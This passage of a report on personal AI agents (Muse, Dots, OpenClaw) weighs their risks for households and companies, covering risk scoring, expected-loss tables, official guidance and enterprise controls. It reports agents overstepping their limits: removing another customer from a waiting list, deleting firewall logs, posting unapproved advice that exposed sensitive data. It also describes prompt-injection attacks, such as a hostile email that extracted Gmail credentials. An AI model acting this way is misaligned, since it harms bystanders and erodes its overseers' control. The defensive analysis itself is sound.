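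The United States has no equivalent of either law. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* says it is still unclear how courts will apply general rules on product liability, consumer protection and agency to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include a false promise about an agent's safeguards. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which are relevant to agents but don't single out Dots. Even a successful case could take years, so an owner who has lost money should go to the bank and the shop first.

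### Losses that no refund repairs

When an agent leaks private data, the payment rules don't apply, and compensation can't make the data private again. European data protection law lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from a company that violated it. The United States has no general federal law of that kind, and the claims people can bring vary by state.

Some leaked information loses its value once the owner acts. A new password makes the old one useless, and a bank can replace a card within days. A home address, like the one Muse gave Matt Robb's buyer, stays useful to a stalker until the person living there moves. A medical diagnosis, a child's school or a friend's secret can't be replaced the way a card can, and the friend never agreed to the risk.

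Deleted data can sometimes be recovered, but only if a backup exists. If an agent sends a message in its owner's name, the owner may lose a job or a friendship before they can explain it. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, said in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love an agent's help but doesn't trust any agent on sale with his email, banking details or health records. He might get his money back after a theft from his bank account, but the only way to protect his email and health records without relying on someone else's safeguards is to keep them away from the agent.

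## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Hed Kovetz doesn't give any agent on sale access to his email, yet email is a popular use of Muse. Both choices can be reasonable, because evidence about attacks and safeguards doesn't determine how much risk is too much. Analysts judge whether the risk is acceptable by scoring severity, estimating the expected loss, setting a limit on the worst case, or comparing the agent with the alternatives, and each method can give the same household a different answer.

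### Severity scores

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage it allows. Version 4.0 rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to systems connected to it. This suits agents because a hijacked agent can reach mailboxes, shops and phones.

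CVSS still fits agents poorly. Westcott (2026) points out in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that methods based on catalogued software flaws were not designed to assess agents. No update removes prompt injection, and the harm from a hostile email depends mostly on what the owner has connected to the agent.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has tried to add what CVSS leaves out. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for agents, AIVSS, came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. An assessor starts with the CVSS score and rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it keeps memory between sessions. Then:

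uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose a hypothetical flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and a working demonstration, and the affected agent's ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is 5 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 3.2, so with weak safeguards the score is 8.2, or "High". If the owner disconnects the smart lock and the payment card, the rating for tools drops from 1 to 0.5. The score falls only to 7.9 and stays "High", even though a thief can no longer open the door or spend money through the agent.

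The mitigation factor has the opposite problem, because one judgment changes the score a lot. If an assessor rates the safeguards as strong, even the worst possible flaw scores 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is "Medium". OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can demonstrate otherwise. A household can't test Muse's safeguards, so it would have to assume they are weak or trust Meta. OWASP also calls the 0.67 provisional and says it came from consensus, not measurements.

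These scores help people decide which of many flaws to fix first. OWASP warns against averaging scores across flaws, and says that equal steps on the scale don't represent equal steps in financial loss. Owners will get more help from its advice on flaws that score much higher in a particular agent than by themselves. If a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, for example, the main problem is the agent's freedom and access, so restricting them will do more good than a patch.

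### A household's expected loss

A household can compare its expected loss in dollars with what the agent is worth to it. Suppose the agent reads 20 hostile items a year, each has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of working, and each success costs the household $500 that nobody refunds. The expected loss is 20 × the success rate × $500, or between $10 and $1,000 a year. If the attempts are independent, the repeated-attempt formula used earlier puts the chance of at least one success in a year between about 2% and 64%.

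| Success rate per item | Expected loss a year | Chance of at least one success | Chance of a $50,000 loss, if 1 success in 100 costs that much and the rest cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.5% | $50 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | $200 | 33% | 1 in 250 |
| 5% | $500 | 64% | 1 in 100 |

If the household values the agent at $200 a year after paying for any subscription, it breaks even when 2% of attacks succeed, and the agent is worth having only if the rate is lower. Nobody has measured this rate well enough to know whether a given household is below 2%. The test results given earlier range from no successful attacks against Dots to nearly a third of attempts succeeding against Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent without its safeguards. A household that gets only crude, mass-produced scams probably faces a rate near the low end.

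The number of hostile items and the $500 loss per successful attack are also guesses. With 200 hostile items a year, even a 0.1% success rate gives an expected annual loss of $100, close to the $125 from five items at a 5% rate. The $500 could fall to almost nothing if the agent pays by credit card and the issuer refunds the charge, or grow if the agent can move money out of a bank account.

The table also leaves out the agent's own mistakes. Muse suggested that Matt Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for an item. One sale a year on those terms would cost ten times the low end of the range for expected losses from attacks. The owner of a well-defended agent may therefore gain more from checking its work than from worrying about attacks.

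The last column shows the rare, severe loss that isn't visible in an average. A family with $3,000 in savings could recover from losing $500 but not $50,000. The table doesn't include the leak of a friend's medical news, because that harm has no price.

### Limits on the worst case

A household can avoid guessing probabilities by asking what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely, then reducing its access until the household could accept the possible harm. The Rule of Two, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends, works similarly by restricting what an agent can combine in one session, however likely an attack is.

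A prepaid card with $150 on it passes this test for most families because they can lose at most $150, while a connection to a smart lock fails for almost everyone. As with other safeguards, the agent must not be able to change the limit.

Applied strictly, though, the method rules out far too much. In the worst case, a thief unlocks an ordinary phone and empties the owner's accounts, but hardly anyone gives up their phone for that reason. Even read-only access to a calendar could let a burglar find out when the owner is away. People have to accept some terrible but very unlikely outcomes, so they still have to consider probability.

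The two methods work better together. The household uses the worst case to rule out losses it couldn't recover from, then uses expected loss to judge the rest. A mistake in the success rate then costs it hundreds of dollars at most, which makes the rough numbers much easier to tolerate.

### Compared with what?

Veronica Rivera told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that both the help and the risk depend on which keys. An agent can therefore be compared with a human assistant. People have hired assistants for centuries even though they can steal, gossip or fall for scams. But a human assistant would probably be suspicious of an email about dentistry that asked for bank statements. Human assistants also have reputations to lose, and a trick that fools one of them is much less likely to fool many others at once than a trick that works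 on an agent. An agent, however, has no motive to embezzle and costs far less. On balance, a trustworthy human is safer with a mailbox, but most households wouldn't hire one anyway.

A browser extension, a small add-on such as a coupon finder, is a more realistic alternative. Many extensions can read every page the user visits, including their bank's. An extension normally runs fixed code, so a stranger can't redirect it with persuasive text. The danger is that the developer, or a later buyer of the business, will send out a malicious update. An extension does less than an agent with access to the user's email, but for a single job such as comparing prices, it also requires less trust.

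Switching to a different agent can leave many of the same risks in place. Trend Micro, a security company, compared OpenClaw with ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, and found that they shared many risks, including prompt injection. However, OpenClaw kept its memory permanently, while ChatGPT Agent typically kept it only for the session, so a note that an attacker plants in memory is more dangerous in OpenClaw.

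People without an agent still click on phishing links, miss payment deadlines and forget to cancel subscriptions, so an agent should be judged on the risk it adds minus any it removes. An agent that catches two forgotten bills a year, each with a $35 late fee, saves its user $70, which is more than the expected loss from attacks at a 0.5% success rate.

### What the published verdicts advise, and for whom

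In early 2026, Gartner, a research firm that advises large organisations, found that OpenClaw "comes with unacceptable cybersecurity risk" and urged administrators to get rid of it, according to The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings*. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* reports that Gartner objected because it considered the design "insecure by default" and because a compromised computer would expose the keys and tokens stored on it. Gartner was particularly worried about employees installing OpenClaw without telling anyone.

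Most of this concerns companies, but the stored keys are just as much of a problem at home. Gartner's position has also become less absolute. In May it offered *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language webinar on how to use OpenClaw safely and how to classify agents by their autonomy and access to data, so it presumably no longer thinks every use is unacceptable.

In December 2025, Gartner told organisations to block AI browsers for the time being. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists reasons that include prompt injection, stolen credentials and mistakes from poor reasoning, all of which can also harm households. Other reasons apply only at work, such as employees having the browser complete their security training. PCMag's *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* quotes Gartner's judgment that the browsers are too risky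 for "most organizations". Gartner was not assessing the risk to someone who uses one to compare hotel prices while logged out.

In September 2026, Patrick Wardle wrote "Please don't install" about Muse, addressing the general public. He had just shown that malware on a Mac could take over the Muse app. According to Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026), a hijacked session could request contacts, calendars and reminders from a linked iPhone, though it could only draft messages there, not send them silently. Part of the attack worked only after the owner clicked the microphone and dictated something.

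Meta soon fixed that flaw, but Wardle's broader point still holds. An assistant that manages a computer can have more access than malware could normally get, which makes it an unusually valuable target for hijacking. This is a strong argument against giving the Mac app wide permissions, but a weaker one against using Muse on the web with a calendar.

Kovetz told CBS News in October that attackers could exploit agents, or that agents could go beyond what their owners asked. He thinks the big technology firms rushed out agents without enough security, and he advises people to be discreet about what they share. His advice is milder than his own practice, since a discreet person could still use an agent that never sees anything sensitive.

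Consumer advice about OpenClaw focuses on skill. Plancorp, a wealth-management firm, tells its clients in *When “Helpful” AI Becomes a Real Security Risk* that the tool leaves non-experts little margin for error. Experts in Northeastern University's *Why the OpenClaw AI agent is a ‘privacy nightmare’* focus on its direct access to apps and files. Sophos says people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. That is sound advice for experimenting, but it rules out nearly all the uses of a personal assistant.

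### The case for using one

An owner who saves ten minutes a day saves about 60 hours a year, worth about $1,200 at $20 an hour. That is more than twice the highest expected loss in the household example. The benefit is at least as uncertain as the risk, but people who look only at the risk will reject agents that would have benefited them. The benefit can also be much larger than this estimate for someone who struggles with forms because of poor eyesight, or who manages an ill parent's appointments on top of a job.

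Personal agents have ordinary uses that don't require a bank password. Meta's examples for Muse, according to Gear Live (2026), include turning saved recipe videos into a grocery list and keeping track of what each dinner guest can't eat. Each morning, the Creator Economy newsletter's writer has an agent called Hermes check email and calendar and pick out the three things that need attention.

People also accept similar risks when they give a cleaner a house key, save card details with dozens of shops, or carry a phone that stays signed in to the email account used to reset all their passwords. Someone who objects to any chance of serious loss from an agent should explain why these risks are different. The best explanation is that people have had decades to learn how often cleaners steal and card details leak, while Muse and Dots only came out in September 2026. That is a good reason to give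 an agent little access at first, but not to refuse it access altogether.

An owner can also contain much of the risk by using a one-time card number, a read-only connector or a separate mailbox. These work even if the model follows a stranger's instructions. The Creator Economy writer is fairly comfortable letting ChatGPT see bank information through Plaid, a service that links apps to bank accounts, but hesitates to type passwords and login codes into ChatGPT's cloud browser. Many people could do the same, which would still expose their transaction history but keep their bank login out of the agent's browser.

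The makers acknowledge that things can go wrong. Meta says that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". TextCortex quotes a much blunter warning from one of OpenClaw's maintainers, who said it is "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't understand how to run a command line. A capable user who reads that warning and then runs OpenClaw on a spare computer has made a defensible choice.

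Robb had more reason than most to give up on personal agents. After the stranger came to his house, he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. But he told Grantham-Philips that he would consider turning it back on, and he has since tested another agent, Grok Bot. He reviews technology for a living, so he may be more forgiving than the average owner.

### Why careful people disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because people are judging different configurations. "OpenClaw" can mean a program on a spare machine with no accounts, or one with administrator rights and access to the family's mailbox. Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Fortune (2026) that the agent's only rule is "that it has no rules", which explains both its appeal and its danger. A verdict on the software alone can't cover everything owners do with it, but Sophos and Wardle would probably agree about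 most individual installations.

People at Cisco have reacted very differently to OpenClaw. Security Boulevard reports that the company's threat researchers called it an "absolute nightmare". Yet a Cisco blog describes a colleague who works on AI security and installed it on a Mac, wanting to hand over chores such as rebooking a restaurant by text message. The researchers were warning about what could happen to users in general, while the colleague was deciding for one Mac and wanted to see what the agent could do.

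The decision also depends on how much risk a person will tolerate. Brookings, a research institute, suggests that people consider how far they trust digital tools with sensitive information, and warns that linking several sources of data can multiply the risks. Trust is a reasonable guide to how much worry someone will accept, but a poor guide to the size of the risk, because trusting an agent doesn't make it harder to fool.

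Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it. Owners can risk $200 of their own money without anyone's permission, but an owner who connects a mailbox containing a sister's letters about her divorce is risking her privacy for the owner's benefit alone. An assessment that counts only the owner's losses will therefore understate the risk of any agent that reads messages. Robb said his case could have been far worse if the stranger had turned up at a more vulnerable person's house.

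Analysts have interests too. Security companies sell protection, and Gartner would look worse if it failed to warn about a breach than if its warnings led people to give up a year of convenience. TextCortex quotes the warnings about OpenClaw and then recommends the kind of business product it sells. The pro-OpenClaw page *Gartner Says Block OpenClaw* accepts Gartner's account of the risk but rejects its advice to block the program. These interests don't make any of them wrong. Wardle's demonstration worked regardless of his motives, and anyone with a Mac could have checked it.

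Warnings deserve extra weight when they go against the speaker's interests. OpenClaw's maintainer was turning away users. Andrew Lee, who founded the agent company Tasklet, told CBS News in a separate report that agents can shop but that his company doesn't recommend it yet because they are "fundamentally hard to trust". Lee could presumably have sold more by recommending it.

### Can owners give informed consent?

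For consent to be informed, owners need to understand what the agent can do, what could go wrong and roughly how likely that is. They also need a real chance to refuse. Robb consented to "always allow" without understanding what it permitted, despite his experience with consumer technology.

The user studies described earlier suggest that he isn't unusual, since volunteers often approved unsafe requests and some beginners found the OpenClaw safety guides confusing. A survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet, reported by the television station KJRH, found that 49% of Americans don't feel confident judging whether a chatbot's financial advice is accurate. One in five of those who followed such advice acted on it at once, without checking further. This is only indirect evidence, because the survey was about advice and not hijacked agents. But judging whether an agent is secure is probably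 harder than checking financial advice, because the owner has nothing to look up.

Apple gave a similar reason when it announced new controls on agents' access to Mac data in October 2026, saying that agents were getting into mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple competes with Meta and benefits from looking protective, but Robb's experience supports the point.

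Security expert Bruce Schneier goes further, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026). He believes the risk of AI hacking is far beyond what personal precautions can handle, so the companies that release agents must be responsible for their safety and governments must act quickly. The newspaper also describes an experiment that supports his view, in which Salt Security researchers sent a hostile email to a test account connected to an agent called Manus. Manus refused a plain version of the attack but was fooled by a disguised one, and the researchers got the account's Gmail and Google Drive credentials. A user in that position would have agreed only to have their email read.

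Schneier is right that owners can't inspect a maker's safeguards and shouldn't be blamed when those fail, but owners' choices still matter. In the same article, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tells OpenClaw users to restrict sensitive data, grant only the permissions a task needs and approve critical actions such as payments. Owners can do all of this without understanding how the attack on Manus worked.

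Even experts don't know how likely a loss is, so owners can't give informed consent based on its probability. They can understand and accept a limited loss, such as "at worst, this card loses $150", but not "whatever someone could do with my mailbox", because they can't list what that includes. Tech Brew (2026) judged in January that neither the safeguards nor the public's awareness of the danger was good enough yet. Makers could improve both by describing the worst outcome in plain words next to each permission before the owner turns it on.

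This doesn't help the people who write to the owner. They never see the permission screen, and asking each of them is impractical. The owner can at least keep an agent out of conversations that someone would clearly want kept private.

### Decisions by use

Letting an agent spend money without supervision needs the most caution. Fox News reports that in a Guardio Labs test, an AI browser asked to buy an Apple Watch ordered it from a fake Walmart shop and handed over the saved payment details. Newer agents may do better, but a fake shop can get paid without hijacking an agent if the agent mistakes it for a legitimate one.

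The verdicts below are for a household that could lose a few hundred dollars without hardship, where the agent's owner reads approval prompts. A household with less money should lower the spending limits, and an owner who approves prompts by reflex should treat "with approval" as "unattended". Each verdict covers one use by itself, so the owner should check the combination again after adding a connector, a major new feature or a change of model.

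| Use | What could go wrong | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a calendar | A stranger learns when the house is empty | Share only free and busy times | Acceptable for most households |
| Searching the web while logged out | The agent recommends a fake shop or gives false information | The owner goes to the shop's known address to pay | Acceptable for most households |
| Reading a separate mailbox | Bookings and bills leak | Password resets go to a different mailbox | Acceptable for most households |
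| Reading the main mailbox | Private messages leak, or a thief resets passwords | Important accounts need a second login check that the agent can't reach | Acceptable only if the mailbox holds little that would badly hurt the owner or anyone else |
| Sending messages with approval | Private information goes to the wrong person | The prompt shows the recipient, full text and attachments | Acceptable if the owner reads every message |
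| Buying with approval | The owner approves a bad purchase or a fake shop | A credit card with a low limit, and a prompt that shows the shop and total price | Acceptable for purchases the owner would check anyway |
| Unattended spending with a cap | The household loses everything up to the cap | A separate card, a cap set by the bank or card issuer, and a weekly look at the charges | Acceptable only for routine purchases, with a cap the household can afford to lose |
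| Unattended spending from the main card or bank account | The household loses its savings or its rent money | No setting makes the worst case affordable | Not acceptable |

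## How a company's assessment differs from a household's

A patient and a dental practice could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent. The patient uses it to move one appointment. If the practice uses it to answer appointment emails, the agent reads messages from thousands of patients who never chose it, and the practice has legal duties to all of them.

This section compares households with companies large enough to have their own security staff. A five-person firm has many of the same legal duties as a larger company, but often has little more expertise or bargaining power than a household.

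| | Household | Company |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Money, accounts, private messages, the home | Customer and staff data, trade secrets, money, the ability to keep working |
| Who decides | Usually the person who wants the agent | Managers and security staff, who may never use it |
| Who is harmed | The owner, the family and people who write to them | Customers, staff and business partners, as well as the company |
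| Evidence it can demand | Whatever makers, researchers and journalists publish | Also audit reports, contract terms and its own tests |
| Controls | Settings in the agent and in each account | Also central rules for many accounts and devices |
| Logs | The history in the agent's app | Records from many systems, kept in one place |
| Who responds to an incident | The owner, with help from the bank and the maker | Named staff with a rehearsed plan |
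| Legal duties | Few, for purely private use | Data protection, breach notices, contracts and industry rules |

### Stakes, decisions and harm

A household mostly protects what belongs to its members. A company also has to protect other people's information and its own ability to operate. If an agent deletes a family's calendar, the family misses a few appointments. The same deletion at a dental group with 12 clinics leaves dentists idle and makes patients in pain wait.

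In a household, the person who wants the agent usually also sets its limits and answers its approval prompts, and can turn the prompts off when they get tired of them. A company can give these jobs to different people, so that a receptionist who saves time with the agent can't widen its permissions. But the security team gets none of the saved time and would be blamed for a breach, so it has a reason to refuse too often. Employees who think a refusal is unreasonable may then use their own agents without asking.

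Households and companies can both overlook harm to outsiders. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, issued a notice about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. The user had no reason to complain, because the assistant had done the job.

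### Evidence, controls and logs

A company about to buy 5,000 subscriptions can ask the maker for an outside audit, negotiate how quickly the maker must report a breach, and have its own testers attack the product, but someone paying $20 a month can't do any of these things.

Companies also have controls that cover many people at once. An administrator can often use a single setting to stop every employee from connecting unapproved apps to company email. Parents who want the same rule at home usually have to change each family member's account separately, and may not have the right to change an adult's.

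A household often has only one convenient record of what its agent did, and the agent's maker supplies it. A company can compare its agent's record with records from its mail server and payment system. If the agent's history shows one sent email and the mail server shows two, someone can investigate the extra one.

### Incidents and legal duties

A large company can have staff on call to disconnect an agent at three in the morning. A household depends on the agent's owner, who may be asleep or on a plane and has probably never practised revoking a connector. But the owner needs nobody's permission to disconnect the agent, whereas a company that runs clinics, for example, may hesitate if doing so would stop work at all of them.

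The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to what people do for purely personal or household purposes. Under the regulation, a company that lets an agent process customer data needs a legal basis for doing so, must protect the data, and must have a contract with any supplier that handles it on the company's behalf. If a breach puts people at risk, the company must normally report it to a regulator within 72 hours.

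In the United States, every state requires businesses to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak, and the health privacy law HIPAA adds duties for most dental practices. Someone whose personal agent leaks a sister's medical news normally has no such duty, although the leak may hurt the sister just as badly. These duties depend on how an agent is used rather than on its software, so a person who uses a personal agent to answer customers of a weekend catering business may take on a business's duties for those customers' data.

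### What official and industry guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice for organisations is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The two US agencies involved were the NSA, which protects national security systems, and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency. They announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026) and 1 May (CISA, 2026).

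The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Most of their examples come from large organisations, but each category has an equivalent at home.

| Category | An example from the guidance | A household equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments | A hostile email reaches an agent that may always buy without asking |
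| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on a permission that it checked only when it started | A permission for one marketplace sale stays on for months |
| Behaviour | An agent that should keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts | An agent takes someone else off a waiting list to get its owner a place |
| Structural | One agent produces a false result, and other agents accept it as true | A friend's hijacked agent sends a hostile message to the owner's agent |
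| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the mistake | An agent books the wrong flight, and nobody kept the original request |

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped, which may be safer than automating it. These limits are stricter than the household verdicts given earlier, which allow an agent to read some private mailboxes, partly because the agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as ordinary businesses. However, the agencies also describe how to have people approve high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

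Security teams also use the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), which more than 100 researchers and practitioners helped to write. Its entries include attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of the agent's tools, poisoned memory, and people trusting an agent's output too readily. Teams can use the list to check whether an assessment has left out a kind of attack, but it doesn't show which of the ten would harm a dental group most, because that depends on what the group's agent can reach.

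*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, divides responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool makers, the websites agents visit, and users. For example, it says deployers should isolate agents, restrict their access and watch for unusual behaviour. The division makes sense because only a user knows which mailbox holds a friend's secrets, and only a developer can retrain a model. But the Forum's members benefit when responsibility moves from developers to everyone else. Users can fairly be held responsible for the permissions they grant, but not for flaws they had no way to detect.

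### A company's procedure, step by step

Suppose the dental group wants an agent to answer patients' emails about changing appointments. The group first lists the agents its staff already use and the systems each one can reach. Some employees won't mention theirs, so the group also checks which outside apps have access to company accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not on it.

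The group next reviews the vendor, asking what data the maker stores, whether it trains models on that data, how soon it would report a breach, and who has tried to hijack the agent. The group should also get a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components, to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. A certificate showing that the maker follows good security procedures is useful, but it is weak evidence of how often a hostile email would succeed. The results of a test like OpenAI's simulated mailbox for Dots would be much better evidence.

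The group then gives the agent its own identity, meaning an account and credentials that no employee shares. If the agent used a receptionist's login, the records couldn't show which of the two had moved an appointment, and cancelling the login would lock out both. With a separate account, the group can also give the agent fewer permissions than the receptionist has.

*Least privilege* means giving an account only the access its task requires. This agent needs to see free slots and move appointments, so its account shouldn't give it access to X-rays, treatment notes or payment records. The agent also shouldn't keep access that it needed only once. The government agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends and checking permissions again for each request. The Forum points out that expiring permissions are awkward for recurring jobs, and answering appointment emails is a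 recurring job. The group could keep the permission to read free slots active all day and have the agent request permission each time it moves an appointment.

If the group chose OpenClaw, it would need further limits. Assured (2026) recommends running it in a container or virtual machine and prohibiting arbitrary downloads from public skill marketplaces. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* suggests replacing general command-line access with a small set of approved commands. Akamai sells security services, but this advice is sound, because an agent that can run only "find a free slot" and "move an appointment" has no command for copying the patient database.

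The agent's activity should go into central logs that the agent can't change, so that it can't erase evidence. The government guidance describes an employee who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, deleting the evidence. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Even then, as with Muse's audit trail, a hijacked agent's actions can look legitimate in the log.

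*Data-loss controls* are programs that inspect the data leaving a company and can block it, for example by stopping an email with hundreds of patient numbers attached. The agencies recommend adjusting these controls to how agents behave. A person might reasonably send one patient's details to a specialist, whereas the booking agent should never send any. The controls work best on recognisable data like card numbers and can miss a secret that the agent has summarised in its own words.

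Before full use, the group should run a trial. It could begin with invented emails, including hostile ones, and then let the agent draft replies for one clinic while a receptionist sends them. Only after that would the agent move real appointments. If it moves 300 without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three. If the 12 clinics change 2,000 appointments a month, that would mean up to 20 mistakes a month. The group should decide beforehand whether it could accept that many, because rejecting the agent will be harder once the staff are used to it.

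The exit plan covers how to cancel the agent's identity, recover the group's data, have the maker delete its copy, and go back to booking by hand, which receptionists need to remember how to do. The group should also record which other systems rely on the agent, because in the guidance's purchasing example other agents gradually came to rely on the hijacked agent's output. A company that discovers these connections only during an emergency may leave a hijacked agent running for fear that shutting it down would stop other systems.

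### How OpenAI runs persistent agents

OpenAI uses agents of this kind in its own operations. It says it secures persistent agents like OpenClaw by combining trusted control-plane services, Codex sandboxing, auto-review, agent identity and observability. A household can copy some of these measures much more easily than others.

| Measure | What the term generally means | What a household can do |
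|---|---|---|
| Control-plane services | Software outside the agent that starts it, sets its limits and stops it | Use a hosted agent and rely on its maker, or maintain a second system |
| Sandboxing | Limits on the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach | Copy it, given some technical skill |
| Auto-review | A separate check on an action before the agent takes it | Use an agent that includes one, as Dots do |
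| Agent identity | An account that belongs to the agent and not to a person | Give the agent its own email address and logins |
| Observability | Records and live measurements of what the agent is doing | Read the agent's history, but without anyone on watch |

The sandbox is the easiest to obtain because people outside OpenAI can use it too. Bolin (2026) explains in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* that Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, can execute commands on a Mac, Linux or Windows computer within file and network limits that the user controls. For example, an owner could stop the agent from opening the folder with the family's tax returns. The limits apply to commands on that computer, so they don't stop an agent from misusing a mailbox through a connector.

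Company safeguards that depend on separate people and systems are harder for a household to copy. A household can't hire someone to watch its agent overnight, and few households have an identity service that can cut the agent off from every account at once.

OpenAI also has an interest in showing that companies can run persistent agents safely. It supports OpenClaw and, according to OpenClaw, has an internal team called Claw Labs that works on shared product improvements.

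In a second example, United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes an organisation-wide installation of OpenClaw in which every workspace has an isolated browser. The browser streams its picture to the user, so a malicious site doesn't run on the user's own computer. Users submit their own keys for model companies and messaging services through a portal that never displays the keys again. The university says administrators can see all active workspaces and suspend a user.

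The university also put two agents between web content and its secrets to keep injected instructions away from keys. Like Muse's separate credential store, this protects the keys but doesn't stop injected instructions from making the agent misuse its access.

Security staff don't prevent every accident. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that one of Meta's in-house agents, similar to OpenClaw, posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Limiting the agent's permissions wouldn't have been enough, because the agent only wrote the post, and the employee who followed it had permissions the agent lacked.

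### When a consumer agent enters a workplace

An employee can connect a personal agent to a company mailbox in a few minutes. AI tools that employees use for work without permission are called *shadow AI*. When the tool is an agent, software the company never reviewed can act with the employee's access. The agent maker's contract is with the employee, so the company may have no right to an audit, a copy of the logs or a warning after a breach.

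*The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) describes how this could happen with OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. An employee installs it on a personal laptop, links it to the company's Slack workspace and talks to it through WhatsApp. The employee can then ask it from anywhere for last quarter's revenue or a summary of a confidential discussion. The answer travels from Slack to the laptop to WhatsApp without passing through the company's email security or data-loss controls. The scenario involves no attacker, and the employee is only trying to get work done.

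Balilti works for Token Security, which reported in January 2026 that employees at 22% of its customers were actively using the program. The figure came from less than a week of analysis, and the report doesn't give the number of customers. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, correctly described it as a share of customer organisations. Business of Tech (2026) misreported it as 22% of employees at those organisations, which would be far more people.

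If one employee in 4,000 used OpenClaw and every company had 1,000 employees, the chance that a company had at least one user would be 1 − (1 − 1/4,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. With 10,000 employees per company, it would be about 92%. Token Security's 22% figure is therefore compatible with very few people using OpenClaw at work, and it depends heavily on how many employees its customers have.

The customers may not be typical either, since they had all bought tools for managing access to their systems. Token Security sells software that finds and restricts such agents, so it gains when companies worry about them. The figure also doesn't show how many of the users lacked permission or had connected company data. But the analysis could have missed agents on personal laptops, and it predates Muse and Dots by months. The figure is reasonable evidence that employees were quick to try OpenClaw, but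 a poor estimate of how many were doing so by the end of 2026.

Muse makes this easier because the employee doesn't have to install a server or write code. Columbus describes a test, which VentureBeat published on 22 September 2026, in which VentureBeat gave Muse seven requests in plain language. The first, 79 words long, produced a working app for tracking business deals, with a table, coloured stages and markers for missing information. The other six added data analysis, file imports and a briefing feature. The app rejected an invalid number and left blank fields blank instead of turning them into zeros.

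In a separate test, VentureBeat connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet and asked it to add a row of deal news, which it did in nine seconds. The test showed that someone with no programming skills could quickly build a tool that colleagues might start to depend on, and that the company's technical staff might never hear of it. It didn't show a leak, or how many employees use Muse this way. Because the spreadsheet belonged to a personal account with no company systems attached, the test also couldn't show whether an employer's controls would have noticed or blocked the change.

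VentureBeat looked for the features a security team would need to oversee Muse. In both Meta's launch documents and the product, VentureBeat found no console for administrators, no way to export activity records to a company's monitoring system, and no link to data-loss controls. Meta didn't answer its request for comment. Individual users could see what their own Muse had done. The missing features aren't a flaw for the consumers Meta built Muse for, but an employer would have to ask each employee for the records.

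Some connections are also hard for a company to find. When an employee clicks "allow" on a service's sign-in page, the service usually records a grant under a standard called OAuth, and an administrator can list and revoke these grants. But an employee can also copy an API key, a long code that lets software use a service, and paste it into Muse. Columbus explains that this creates no OAuth grant, so a company that checks only grants will miss the connection. The company would also have to check which keys its services have issued and how those keys have been used.

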